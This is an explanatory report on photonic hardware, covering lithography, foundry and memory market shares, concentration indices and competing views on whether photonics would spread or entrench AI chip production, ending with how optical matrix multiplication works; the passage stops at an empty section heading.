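# Photonic hardware and the concentration of AI chip production

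## What photonic hardware is and who makes AI chips today

Photonic hardware carries or processes data using light instead of electric current. Telecoms companies have sent long-distance traffic through glass fibre for decades, and data centres now use the same technique to link the thousands of processors that train and run large AI models. Some companies also build devices that use light for part of the calculation itself. A chip that guides, modulates or detects light is called a photonic chip, or photonic integrated circuit. Factories can often make these chips with equipment that is too old to make modern processors.

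Old equipment matters because so few companies can make the electronic chips that run AI. One company fabricates nearly all of the most advanced processors, another sells the machines that print their finest patterns, and three make the memory that sits beside them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists this concentrated supply chain among the properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. Whether photonics could change this concentration depends on the kind of photonic hardware and the step of the supply chain.

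### Design

Most companies that design AI processors don't own a factory that can make them. They pay a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates, covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Together, their chips provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, and Nvidia is the largest of the five.

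A company's share of AI chip production depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI converts each chip into equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's most widely used processor in 2023 and 2024, by dividing the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Measuring by money spent would make Nvidia's share look larger, because its customers pay its full selling price, while Google has mostly paid a supply partner, Broadcom, for chips Google designed itself. Most of the estimates have a 90% confidence interval spanning roughly a factor of two, so small differences in share mean little.

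Designers in turn rely on specialised software. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* reports that American firms held 96% of the market for it around 2021. Lin doubts that this lead gives lasting control, because software and blueprints cross borders more easily than machines do.

### Lithography, and why the newest chips need EUV

The foundry builds the design up in layers on a disc of silicon, the wafer. For each layer a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other tools then etch away or deposit material where the pattern directs. The finest line that the machine can print in one exposure follows a simple rule:

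smallest feature ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k is lower for better processes, but its physical minimum is 0.25 for a single exposure.

Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The best of them, immersion machines, hold a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. At a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) they cannot print lines finer than about 36 nm in one pass. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Their aperture is only 0.33, yet they reach 13 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. (The names of process nodes, the generations of chipmaking technology, are no guide to these dimensions. No line on a "3 nm" chip is 3 nm wide.)

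A foundry without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by printing one dense layer in several offset passes. According to Tom's Hardware, a 7 nm process takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. SMIC, China's largest foundry, made a 7 nm phone processor for Huawei this way, but production took much longer than with EUV, and outsiders doubt whether enough of the chips worked. Down to about 5 nm, foundries therefore need EUV more for cost and yield (the share of chips that work) than because the chips are physically impossible to make without it.

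At mature nodes, such as those used for most car and industrial chips, the features are coarse enough to print with a single DUV exposure, so EUV would only add expense. The channels that carry light across a silicon photonic chip are even coarser, typically several hundred nanometres wide. Advanced factories need both kinds of machine, because even a 3 nm chip uses EUV for only a handful of critical layers and DUV for most of the others.

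ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of EUV machines and holds about 83% of the overall lithography market. It shipped 48 EUV machines and 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025. A current EUV model costs roughly $180 million. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has blocked such sales since 2019.

China is trying to build its own lithography machines. By July 2026 it had begun to produce immersion DUV machines (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and adds that the Chinese EUV prototype has yet to make a chip. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates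 that the source is three to five years from mass production. By comparison, the films that protect ASML's masks already work with 380-watt sources.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged in an older brief, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. Five DUV machines a year is some evidence against that forecast, but not enough to refute it.

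### Fabrication

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) held 75% of the world foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung was second with 6.4%, followed by SMIC with 5%, Taiwan's UMC with 4% and the American company GlobalFoundries with 3%. The two main trackers gave similar figures for TSMC's share in the previous quarter. Counterpoint Research put it at 73%, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put it at 72.5%.

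TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* gives TSMC 68% of the open foundry market in 2025 but only about 32% of all semiconductor manufacturing, which includes companies that make their own chips. For advanced chips alone, the commonly cited figure is more than 90%. Cambou (2026), in *Three Misconceptions About the $402B Semiconductor Foundry Industry*, argues that even this figure often understates TSMC's lead because people define "advanced" inconsistently.

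Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but they are far from having the capacity to take over Nvidia's orders. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* finds no alternative to TSMC at comparable volume and yield. It reports that too few of Samsung's most advanced chips work for it to absorb large orders, and that Intel's newest process will not reach normal yields until 2027. TSMC told customers to expect price rises of 5% to 10% on its 5 nm and finer nodes from January 2026, as one would expect of a company whose customers cannot leave. A new competitor would also need a factory, which Yole Group estimates would cost more than $30 billion at the most advanced nodes.

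### Memory and packaging

A fast processor is wasted if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up the flow of data by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the processor. Three companies make it in volume. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), South Korea's SK hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding).

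The ranking within this trio changes quickly. A year earlier SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. The investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein inferred both numbers from regional export statistics, so the order is not certain. The trio's membership has been much more stable. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the wider market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, from 4% to 10% in a year, but still does not appear in Counterpoint Research's HBM table.

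The last step joins processor and memory in one package. Ordinary circuit boards cannot hold enough fine wiring between the two, so TSMC mounts them side by side on a base with much denser connections, a process it calls CoWoS. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC strengthening foundry leadership amid strong AI and packaging demand* (2025) projected that TSMC's CoWoS capacity would reach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, mainly to serve Nvidia and the designers of custom AI chips. Specialist packaging companies such as ASE also earn money from this demand, so packaging is somewhat less exclusive than fabrication. AI-related demand for advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026.

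### Three kinds of photonic hardware

The word "photonics" covers products that stand in very different relations to this chain.

An optical module, or transceiver, is a pluggable unit at the end of a fibre. It replaces copper cable, which works well over short distances. As data rates climb, however, the signal in copper weakens and picks up interference, and boosting it takes more and more power. AI clusters are also growing physically larger, which lengthens the cables. *Shifting supply chains in the era of photonics* (Takahashi, 2026) describes how optical modules send the signal as light instead. A laser produces a beam, and a modulator varies it to encode the electrical signal. The beam travels down the fibre to a second module, where a photodiode converts it back into current. Manufacturers once assembled modules by hand from separate lasers, diodes and lenses. Now they place many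 of these parts on a photonic chip, often made of silicon. Silicon can guide and modulate light but cannot usefully emit it, so the laser has to be made from another material, nearly always indium phosphide.

Companies already sell optical modules in volume. Revenue at Tower, the world's seventh-largest foundry, rose 11.2% in the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce attributes the growth to photonic chips and supporting electronics for AI optical modules. Tower's revenue of $460 million that quarter was less than 1% of the foundry market.

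Co-packaged optics replaces the pluggable module by moving the optical converter into the same package as a switch chip, which routes traffic between processors. Signals then cross less copper, which cuts delay and power use. The converter may later move in beside the AI processor. The laser usually stays outside the package because it is sensitive to heat and the neighbouring chip can run at more than 80 degrees Celsius. Engineers place it in a separate air-cooled unit at the front of the equipment. Its light must cross additional fibres and connectors before it carries any data, so the laser must emit about 300 milliwatts or more, compared with about 70 for lasers in silicon photonic modules. Co-packaged optics is at an earlier commercial stage than pluggable modules. Takahashi describes Nvidia as still securing lasers before its rollout of co-packaged switches.

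A photonic processor uses light to do some of the multiplication and addition that neural networks require, replacing some of the arithmetic circuits in an AI processor. No company sells photonic processors in quantities comparable to those of optical modules or electronic AI chips. The five designers in Epoch AI's database all rely on electronic processors for their AI chip sales. They account for the large majority of world capacity, so any overlooked photonic competitor could have only a small share.

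The term "photonic chips" covers both optical links, which data-centre owners buy together with electronic processors, and photonic processors, which would compete with electronic ones for the same work. An owner that buys more electronic processors also needs more optical modules or co-packaged optics. A boom in optical links therefore does not reduce demand for TSMC's wafers and SK hynix's memory, except where faster links let a buyer make do with a larger number of weaker chips. Older factories can make the photonic products that sell well today, but that does not mean they can make a substitute for an Nvidia processor.

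### Measuring concentration

Economists usually summarise how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the companies in it:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so the index rises when the leader grows even if the number of companies stays the same. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

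Nobody publishes a full table of market shares for leading-edge logic, meaning the most advanced processors as opposed to memory, but the shares can be roughly estimated. TSMC had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026 and earned 79% of its wafer revenue at 7 nm or finer, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. Its advanced business therefore makes up about 59% of the whole foundry market. If all of Samsung's 6.4% share is advanced too, the advanced market is about 65.7% of the foundry market. TSMC has 90% of that advanced market and Samsung has 10%, so the index is 90² + 10² = 8,200.

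TSMC's share would be higher if this simplified estimate excluded Samsung's less advanced foundry work, and lower if it included SMIC's 7 nm chips. The estimate also omits chips that Intel makes for its own use. The result is still close to the widely cited figure of more than 90% for TSMC, and no plausible correction would bring the index near 1,800.

| Market | Shares | Index | Source of shares |
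|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| Leading-edge logic, Q3 2026 | TSMC about 90%, Samsung about 10% | about 8,200 | Estimate from Counterpoint Research and 박 |
| All foundry work, Q3 2026 | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6.4%, others 5% or less | about 5,700 | Counterpoint Research |
| HBM, Q2 2026 | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | about 3,900 | Counterpoint Research |

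HBM scored about 4,800 a year earlier with the same three suppliers. The whole drop came from Samsung taking share from SK hynix. This helps buyers, who now have a stronger second source, but it doesn't help a government that worries about all three suppliers at once.

### Companies, countries and governments

The index can also measure concentration by country instead of by company, and the result may be very different. Two of the three HBM makers are South Korean. Grouping the makers by the country of their headquarters gives South Korea a share of 83% and the United States 18%, which raises the index from about 3,900 to about 7,200.

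Foundry location also differs from ownership. Silicon Semiconductor's *Semiconductor foundry landscape to transform by 2030* reports Yole Group's finding that American companies account for 57% of world demand for wafers, while only about 10% of foundry capacity is under their control at home. Taiwan has 23% of capacity and 4% of demand. Its share of capacity is far below TSMC's 75% market share because capacity is measured in wafers and market share in revenue. A wafer of simple power chips adds as much to capacity as a wafer of AI processors that sells for many times the price.

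China shows how a market can look much more concentrated when shares are counted by government rather than by company. It had 21% of world foundry capacity in 2024 and was on course for 30% by 2030, according to Evertiq's *Semiconductor foundry landscape to transform by 2030* (2025). (Yole Group's 2026 edition moves the date for reaching 30% to 2031.) Several companies share this capacity. SMIC had 5.4% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce's revenue figures imply a little over 2% for HuaHong and under 1% for Nexchip. The concentration index squares each company's share, so shares this small add very little to it, even though the Chinese government could give all three companies the same order at once.

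ASML is Dutch and needs Dutch export licences, but American pressure kept its EUV lithography machines out of China. CSET's brief proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan control lithography exports together, since Dutch and Japanese companies sell the essential machines and some of the research behind them takes place in America. For a Chinese buyer, supply is almost totally concentrated if the three governments act together, and less so if they disagree. Company market shares don't show whether the governments are acting together in a given year.

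A market with many suppliers can still depend on a single supplier further up the chain. If ten foundries of equal size all buy a necessary tool from the same company, the foundry market scores 1,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the tool market scores 10,000, and whoever controls the tool can stop all ten foundries. Mature chipmaking is somewhat like this. In Lin's data from around 2021, two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, sold 96% of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material for EUV and DUV printing.

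The market for older lithography machines is less concentrated than the market for EUV machines. In the same data, Nikon, ASML's Japanese rival, had 9% of sales of immersion DUV machines and 43% of sales of the simpler "dry" type, and ASML had the rest. The concentration index is 10,000 for EUV, about 8,400 for immersion and about 5,100 for dry machines. A photonic chip that needs only dry lithography avoids the EUV monopoly, but there are still only two suppliers of dry machines, both from countries that already restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Nearly every silicon photonic device also contains an indium phosphide laser, and as of 2026 only a handful of companies can make the high-power lasers that co-packaged optics requires.

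## Three views of what photonics would do to chip concentration

Some people expect photonics to let many more companies and countries make AI hardware (the spreading view). Others expect it to add scarce lasers and materials to a supply chain that already depends on a few companies (the dependence view). Sceptics about photonic processors think that light will do too little of AI's computation to change who makes the chips (the narrowness view).

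Few of the people involved set out to address market concentration. Company founders were promoting products, economists were discussing China's rivalry with the United States, and optics researchers were describing the limits of their devices. Each argument below therefore combines steps that different people stated at different times. In the dependence and narrowness arguments, the last step is an inference that none of them states outright.

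### The spreading view

At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. The features on a photonic chip are large enough to print with older lithography machines.
2. Many countries already have factories with such machines.
3. Photonic chips, with older electronics around them, can do AI work that otherwise takes the most advanced electronic chips.
4. Therefore many more companies and countries could make competitive AI hardware, and TSMC and ASML would lose much of their hold on it.

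The argument depends mostly on the claim about performance. Older factories already make most car and industrial chips without weakening TSMC, because those chips cannot replace an Nvidia processor.

Yichen Shen stated the performance claim clearly in 2020, three years after he founded the optical computing company Lightelligence to build on his doctoral research. At a technology conference in Suzhou, he said that photonic chips were "not particularly dependent on manufacturing processes" and that nobody restricted the technology. He said his company could therefore use 28 nm electronics to get the effect of 7 nm electronics. Matthew Reynolds, then a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), translated the remarks in *Controlling Light*, which CSIS published in January 2024.

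The reasoning behind Shen's comparison is that a 7 nm process helps an AI processor largely by fitting more arithmetic circuits into the same area. If light does the multiplication, the chip needs fewer of those circuits, and the remaining electronics mainly have to feed numbers in and read results out. A 28 nm factory may be good enough to make those electronics, and China has such factories.

Optical links offer another way to make do with older electronics, because a system slowed by data transfer can gain more from faster links than from better processors. Lightelligence's Hummingbird accelerator connects 28 nm chips with light. The company claimed that Hummingbird beat competitors on some AI tasks but, as CSIS notes, did not publish the figures. Hummingbird shows that older technology may suffice, but it did not reduce dependence on TSMC, which made its electronic chips.

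Shen was still optimistic in July 2026, predicting that silicon photonic chips would grow from under 3% of the chips in computing centres to over 30% within five years (Shanghai Municipal Government, *'Shanghai takes the lead'*, 2026). These are shares of the number of chips, not of computing power, so a chip that only carries data counts as much as one that calculates. The project he described in the same interview is a cluster of 10,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the electronic processors that run most AI), so it still depends on GPU manufacturers.

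Two Chinese economists went further than Shen. Chen Wenling, of the government-backed China Center for International Economic Exchanges, said in March 2023 that photonic chips could allow China "to change lanes and overtake". The idea is that a country far behind in one technology doesn't need to catch up if competition moves to another where nobody has a long lead. Chen expected a Chinese production line for photonic chips to be complete that year. Chen said the line would put China at the forefront and might even "completely change the chip technology route", with chips more than 1,000 times better than existing ones in speed and capacity. Ten months later, CSIS still found the line's status unclear.

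The same month, Yao Yang, dean of the National School of Development at Peking University, told the Bo'ao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, that the United States was hurting itself with its chip restrictions because photonic chips would eventually make electronic ones obsolete. In September 2023 he too talked of changing lanes to overtake, and he later wrote that China's lead in photonic chips put it in a position to "break through first".

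The spreading view follows easily if Yao is right that electronic chips will become obsolete, but people who build photonic chips tend to predict something milder. Jin Xianmin, who runs CHIPX, a photonic chip centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is very confident that China can do without EUV. But in ICviews' *Photonic Chips* (2025) he expects "optoelectronic integration", in which light is used where electronics is too slow but does not replace electricity. Jin also thinks the main barriers are the need for a deep understanding of the physics and long experience with the manufacturing process, not equipment. If so, centres that already have this experience would benefit, but the spreading view would be weaker, because a country with old machines and no such experience could not simply start making photonic chips.

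Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, makes a more careful case in *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips*. China has plenty of the older machines, and its companies have grown strong in lasers and fibre optics, which use techniques similar to those for photonic chips. Hmaidi expects China to take a leading role, but she says AI data centres will benefit only if photonic chips perform as promised.

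Some Chinese supporters of photonics also see a new weakness in it. Gong Qihuang, a physicist and the president of Peking University, was the speaker at a February 2023 Politburo study session on self-reliance in science. In *纳光电子与光子芯片研究*, 龚, 罗 and colleagues (2023) argue that photonic chips could help China escape its chip shortage and gain a first-mover advantage. They also describe photonic chips as a chokepoint technology in their own right, on which China may face new foreign restrictions.

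The premise about old machines may not hold if photonic devices shrink. In the same paper, 龚 and colleagues want to take them from the micrometre scale to the nanometre scale, because today's devices are too large to combine well with electronic circuits. A big photonic circuit may not even fit within the roughly 2.5 by 2.5 centimetres that a standard chip mask covers. If researchers succeed, the best photonic chips may need better lithography than current ones do.

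Concern with sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to supply itself, leads European companies to the view that photonics would spread chip production more widely. The Stuttgart company Q.ANT (2025) added €14 million of its own machinery to an existing chip factory to make photonic processors from thin-film lithium niobate, a material that modulates light quickly with little power. It called the project a blueprint for "democratizing production capacity". "You can up-cycle older fabs for photonic chips," its chief executive, Michael Förtsch, told Clarke in *Q.ANT opens pilot line for optical processor production*.

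Akhetonics, another German start-up, wants to build a processor that works entirely with light. Its co-founder Leonardo del Bino says in SPRIND's *Let there be light* that the company plans chips at around 130 nm and that Europe already has tens of factories that can make them. PIC Magazine's *Akhetonics raises €6 million for all optical processor* reports that the company presents its all-European supply chain as a way to depend less on advanced fabrication in Asia.

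The €14 million spent on Q.ANT's line is a tiny fraction of the $30 billion or more that a leading-edge factory costs, but the line is also much smaller. It can process 1,000 wafers a year and might reach 10,000, while TSMC's advanced packaging lines alone were due to handle 100,000 a month by the end of 2026. "We are not replacing GPUs," Förtsch said at the launch. His processors would sit beside GPUs in the same server, so a customer would still have to buy the GPUs.

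That may be enough for sovereignty, because a government that wants a domestic supply of some useful processor can get it without any change in TSMC's market share. For the spreading view to hold, production must also be large enough for buyers elsewhere to switch.

The Chinese and European hopes would also lead to different markets. If tens of factories in many countries made competitive hardware, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would fall steeply. If only China switched to photonics, it would join TSMC as a second large producer, and a market split equally between two producers still scores 5,000, which is highly concentrated. Production could also cluster within China. Shen moved Lightelligence's centre of operations from Boston to Shanghai in 2020 partly because the whole semiconductor industry there lies within a five-kilometre radius. A single new producer outside American control could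 still matter more for export controls than ten new ones in allied countries.

### The dependence view

The rival argument starts from the photonic products that companies already sell in volume:

1. These products carry data between advanced electronic processors and do not replace them.
2. They need parts and materials that copper links do not, above all indium phosphide lasers.
3. Few companies can supply those parts, and newcomers cannot easily join them.
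4. Therefore buyers of AI hardware will depend on new bottlenecks in addition to the old ones.

Lightmatter, Lightelligence's American competitor, shows why many in the industry accept the premise about carrying data. In 2020 its chief executive, Nick Harris, was promoting photonic processors that the company said would outperform Nvidia's best chip at the time, according to China Brief's *Illuminating the Future*. By September 2025 he was arguing that the next thousandfold gain in AI performance would come from optical links between chips, according to Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* (2025). He said chips can exchange data only along their edges, which have run out of room. Lightwave's *Lightmatter’s Harris on electrical bottlenecks for scaling AI with optics* lists the company's priorities as interconnects, lasers "and eventually compute itself".

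The warning about dependence comes from Mika Takahashi, an analyst at the market research firm IDTechEx, rather than from Harris, who was selling optical links. About 70% of the world's indium comes from China, which began to require export licences for it in 2025. Only a few companies turn it into indium phosphide wafers, and only a few make the strongest lasers. Takahashi sees Nvidia's investments of $2 billion each in the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent as an attempt to secure supply.

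Dependence may also move from one group of companies to another. Most of the value added in silicon optical parts comes from assembly, because lasers, lenses and fibres must line up to within a thousandth of a millimetre. Optical module makers do this work today. Takahashi expects co-packaged optics to shift it to the companies that make network switches and, eventually, processors. Nvidia, which already leads the market, makes both, so the change could widen its reach.

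TSMC could gain as well. China Brief reports that by 2023 the company had about 200 people working on silicon photonics and was collaborating with Nvidia and Broadcom. Older machines suffice for photonic chips, which is the basis for the view that photonics would spread production, but TSMC owns older machines too. It also has the advanced packaging lines that join optical parts to processors, which most owners of older factories lack.

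The executives who talk most about scarce photonics are describing a shortage, which leaves open how long the new dependence would last. In November, *AI is photonics’ killer app. Can chipmakers keep up?* (Mereu, 2026) covered an industry conference in Eindhoven. Johan Feenstra of the Dutch foundry SMART Photonics told the conference that lasers were expected to grow by around 50% a year and that this growth was "limited by supply, not by demand".

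A shortage can occur without concentration, because even a hundred sellers working at full capacity may not meet demand. High demand also attracts investment. Anna Tatarczak of Coherent told the same conference that the industry knows how to make what its customers want and that demand now justifies building the capacity. SMART Photonics is helping to build a factory in Eindhoven that should deliver its first customer batches in 2028. STMicroelectronics, a large European chipmaker, had shelved silicon photonics for lack of a market but returned to it three years ago. It now ships in volume, with Amazon's cloud division as its lead customer.

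The inference from today's shortage to lasting concentration therefore goes beyond what Takahashi and the executives said. Whether concentration lasts depends on who owns the new capacity. If Coherent and Lumentum build most of it, buyers will have more lasers but the same few suppliers. Takahashi gives some reasons to expect this. Both companies control production from the wafer to the finished device, and they keep much of the knowledge of how to grow the crystal layers in-house. The Eindhoven factory is evidence against lasting concentration, but only modest evidence until it has customers.

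Chinese manufacturers have a similar worry about factories. In *西北首条8英寸硅光中试线通线 助力陕西撬动千亿光子产业* (何, 2025), Yang Junhong, who runs a photonics institute in Shaanxi province, says that European and American organisations control most of the world's pilot lines for silicon photonics. Chinese companies that use them pay high fees, wait a long time and get lower priority for capacity than other customers. The institute's own new line uses a 130 nm process package from imec, a Belgian research centre. This suggests that a country can own suitable tools and still need a process developed elsewhere, since none of this work involves EUV or any other machine that China lacks.

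### The narrowness view

Sceptics about photonic processors look at what happens inside the device:

1. An AI processor has to perform many kinds of operation, accurately and under the control of software.
2. Light is good at one of them, matrix multiplication, and electronics must do most of the rest.
3. Converting data between current and light takes time and energy, which can use up the gain.
4. Therefore photonic processors will replace few advanced electronic ones and will leave the concentration of chip production roughly as it is.

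Reynolds made much of this case in a 2024 CSIS article. He called the capabilities of photonic processors "narrowly focused", unlike those of general-purpose electronic chips, and pointed out that they would also need new software. He thought optical computing was possibly years, if not decades, away. But he also gave the main reason for doubting that their narrow focus makes them unimportant, which is that matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of the operations when a trained neural network runs.

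A standard formula, Amdahl's law, shows how much the remaining 10% matters. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and everything else stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Lightelligence advertised its 2021 optical computing system, PACE, as 25 to 100 times faster than Nvidia's leading GPU on certain tasks. If light sped up 90% of the work by those factors, the whole job would run about 7 to 9 times faster. The limit would be 10 times, even if the optical part took no time at all. This estimate treats 90% of operations as 90% of the running time, which is only roughly true. DIGITIMES reports that in 2026 Shen put the current overall gain at 5 to 10 times and said that conversion between light and electronics causes delay. A gain that large on the models that AI companies run would still greatly strengthen his 28 nm argument.

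Optics and computing researchers have described the physical limits in more detail. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a survey of unconventional ways to build neural networks in hardware, names three. The wavelength of light makes optical components orders of magnitude larger than transistors, so fewer fit on a chip. Noise and temperature changes typically limit precision to between 4 and 8 bits, so the device can distinguish only 16 to 256 values. Converting signals between optical and electronic form can cancel the benefit of using light unless the device does enough optical computing between conversions.

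The large size of photonic components and the overhead of converting between light and current make each other worse. A device that multiplies N numbers by an N × N matrix performs N² multiplications. It has to convert N numbers into light and N results back into current, so it performs N ÷ 2 multiplications per conversion, not counting the work of loading the matrix. That is 32 when N = 64 and 500 when N = 1,000. A larger N spreads the overhead over more multiplications, but large components make it hard to fit a device with a large N on a chip. The coarse features that let old factories make photonic chips are therefore also a reason the chips struggle to compete.

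Other recent work also emphasizes the surrounding electronics. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that the optical core never works alone in a realistic system, and that data converters and memory connections determine how fast it can run. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) aims to be "optimistic but realistic" and starts with the power and chip area that conversion takes up. The OPTICompt Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University says that purely optical chips are fast but struggle with complex tasks, and that adding electronics to handle those tasks brings back the delay and power use.

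Most of these researchers still see a use for photonic computing. *Beyond Silicon* describes it as well suited to speeding up work in servers, and the other papers explore ways to combine light and electronics well. Zou Weiwen, who directs a photonic computing laboratory that opened in Shanghai in June 2026, calls the technology an important route to more computing power but concedes that it faces "fundamental scientific challenges" and lacks mature software, according to The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab* (2026). His admissions count for more than a competitor's criticism would, because he has good reason to sound hopeful.

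But the limits they describe apply to the devices of 2025 and 2026, and photonic devices are improving. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that two photonic chips had matched electronic ones in raw performance by April 2025. Reynolds is more sceptical of the processors available when he wrote than of the technology itself. He thought that photonics might give China a partial route to the leading edge, and he warned the United States against assuming that its controls had set a permanent ceiling.

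None of the researchers discusses TSMC's market share. The conclusion about concentration applies only to photonic processors, not optical links, so a person can believe both that light will do little computing and that lasers will become a serious bottleneck. The narrowness view and the spreading view conflict more sharply because they imply opposite conclusions about the same device.

### The questions that divide them

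Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

| Question | Spreading view | Dependence view | Narrowness view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI computing can light do? | Enough to make up for older electronics | Little so far, since its main job is to carry data | Mostly one kind of operation, at low precision |
| What does it still need? | Electronics from mature factories | Advanced processors, memory and packaging | Converters, memory and electronic processors |
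| Who can make it? | Many countries with older tools | Few companies that can also assemble and package it | Matters little if few buyers want it |
| Who controls its inputs? | Domestic or varied suppliers | A few makers of lasers and materials | Matters little for processors |
| Does China gain? | Yes, because it no longer needs EUV | In some inputs, while it stays dependent in others | Only in special tasks |

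The spreading view holds only if nearly all of these questions have favourable answers. Even if light computes very well, for instance, a photonic processor might still need high-bandwidth memory from the same three companies. The dependence view rests on optical links, so it could still hold if photonic processors did poorly, but it would fail if enough new companies learned to make lasers. The most damaging result for the narrowness view would be a photonic processor that ran ordinary AI models more cheaply than a GPU, with the cost of all conversion and memory included.

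Photonic hardware could help China well before it reduced anyone else's dependence on TSMC. To change the world market, it would have to win over buyers who can choose Nvidia's best chips. For a Chinese buyer who can't get those chips, it would only have to beat what SMIC can make without EUV.

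## How much AI computing light can do

Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices by vectors. The vector x holds the numbers that enter a layer of the network, and the matrix W holds the weights that the network learned in training. Each output is a sum of N products:

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + Wᵢ₃x₃ + …

A multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. An electronic chip needs about 1,200 transistors for one 8-bit multiplication, according to Q.ANT's *The Photonic AI Accelerator* (2026). A photonic chip can do the same multiplication with a single optical element.

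### Multiplying with light

A photonic processor first turns its input numbers into light. A laser feeds N parallel channels on the chip, and a digital-to-analog converter turns each number into a voltage. The voltage drives a modulator, which dims the light in its channel. If full brightness stands for 1, 80% brightness stands for 0.8.

Many designs then multiply with an interferometer. It splits a beam into two arms, delays the light in one of them slightly and joins the arms again. With no delay, the two waves line up and all the light leaves through one exit. With a delay of half a wavelength, they cancel at that exit and the light leaves through the other. In between, the power at the first exit follows a cosine-squared rule:

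power out = power in × cos²(φ ÷ 2)

Here φ is the delay written as an angle, where 360° is one whole wavelength. To multiply 0.8 by 0.25, the chip sends in a beam at 80% brightness and sets φ to 120°. Half of φ is 60°, and cos²(60°) = 0.25, so a quarter of the light gets through and the beam comes out at 20% brightness.

Addition is simpler, because a photodetector hit by several beams produces a current proportional to their total power. But power can't be negative, so a chip that works this way has to handle positive and negative weights separately and subtract one result from the other.

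A mesh of interferometers avoids the problem by using the amplitude of the light wave instead of its power. Amplitude can be negative, because a wave delayed by half a wavelength has troughs where it would have had peaks. Each interferometer mixes two neighbouring channels, and N(N − 1) ÷ 2 of them can apply any unitary matrix to N channels, which means they can mix the channels in any way that keeps the total power the same.

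The weight matrix of a neural network is almost never unitary. However, the singular value decomposition splits any matrix into three factors that a chip can reproduce:

W = U Σ V†

U and V† are unitary, and Σ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. An ordinary computer works out the three factors in advance. The light then crosses a mesh set to V†, a column of N interferometers that dim each channel according to Σ, and a second mesh set to U. This takes N² interferometers, the same as the number of weights in W. For N = 64, each mesh has 2,016 and the column has 64, for a total of 4,096. Since the chip can dim light but not amplify it, the computer first divides W by its largest singular value and scales the results back up afterwards.

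At the far end, photodetectors turn the light back into current. A detector measures only power, which has no sign, so a mesh needs a reference beam to tell positive amplitudes from negative ones. Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* describes the full path of the data through PACE, the company's processor. The input numbers leave a memory on the electronic chip and pass through converters and modulators into the optical matrix. Light carries the data only from the modulators to the detectors, and the results then return through amplifiers and a second set of converters.

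Designs without a mesh make different compromises. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes meshes as flexible but bulky. Tiny rings that respond to one colour of light take up much less room, but small temperature changes disturb them. PACE works with brightness instead of amplitude, which makes it easier to calibrate and less sensitive to heat.

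### Why the size of the matrix matters

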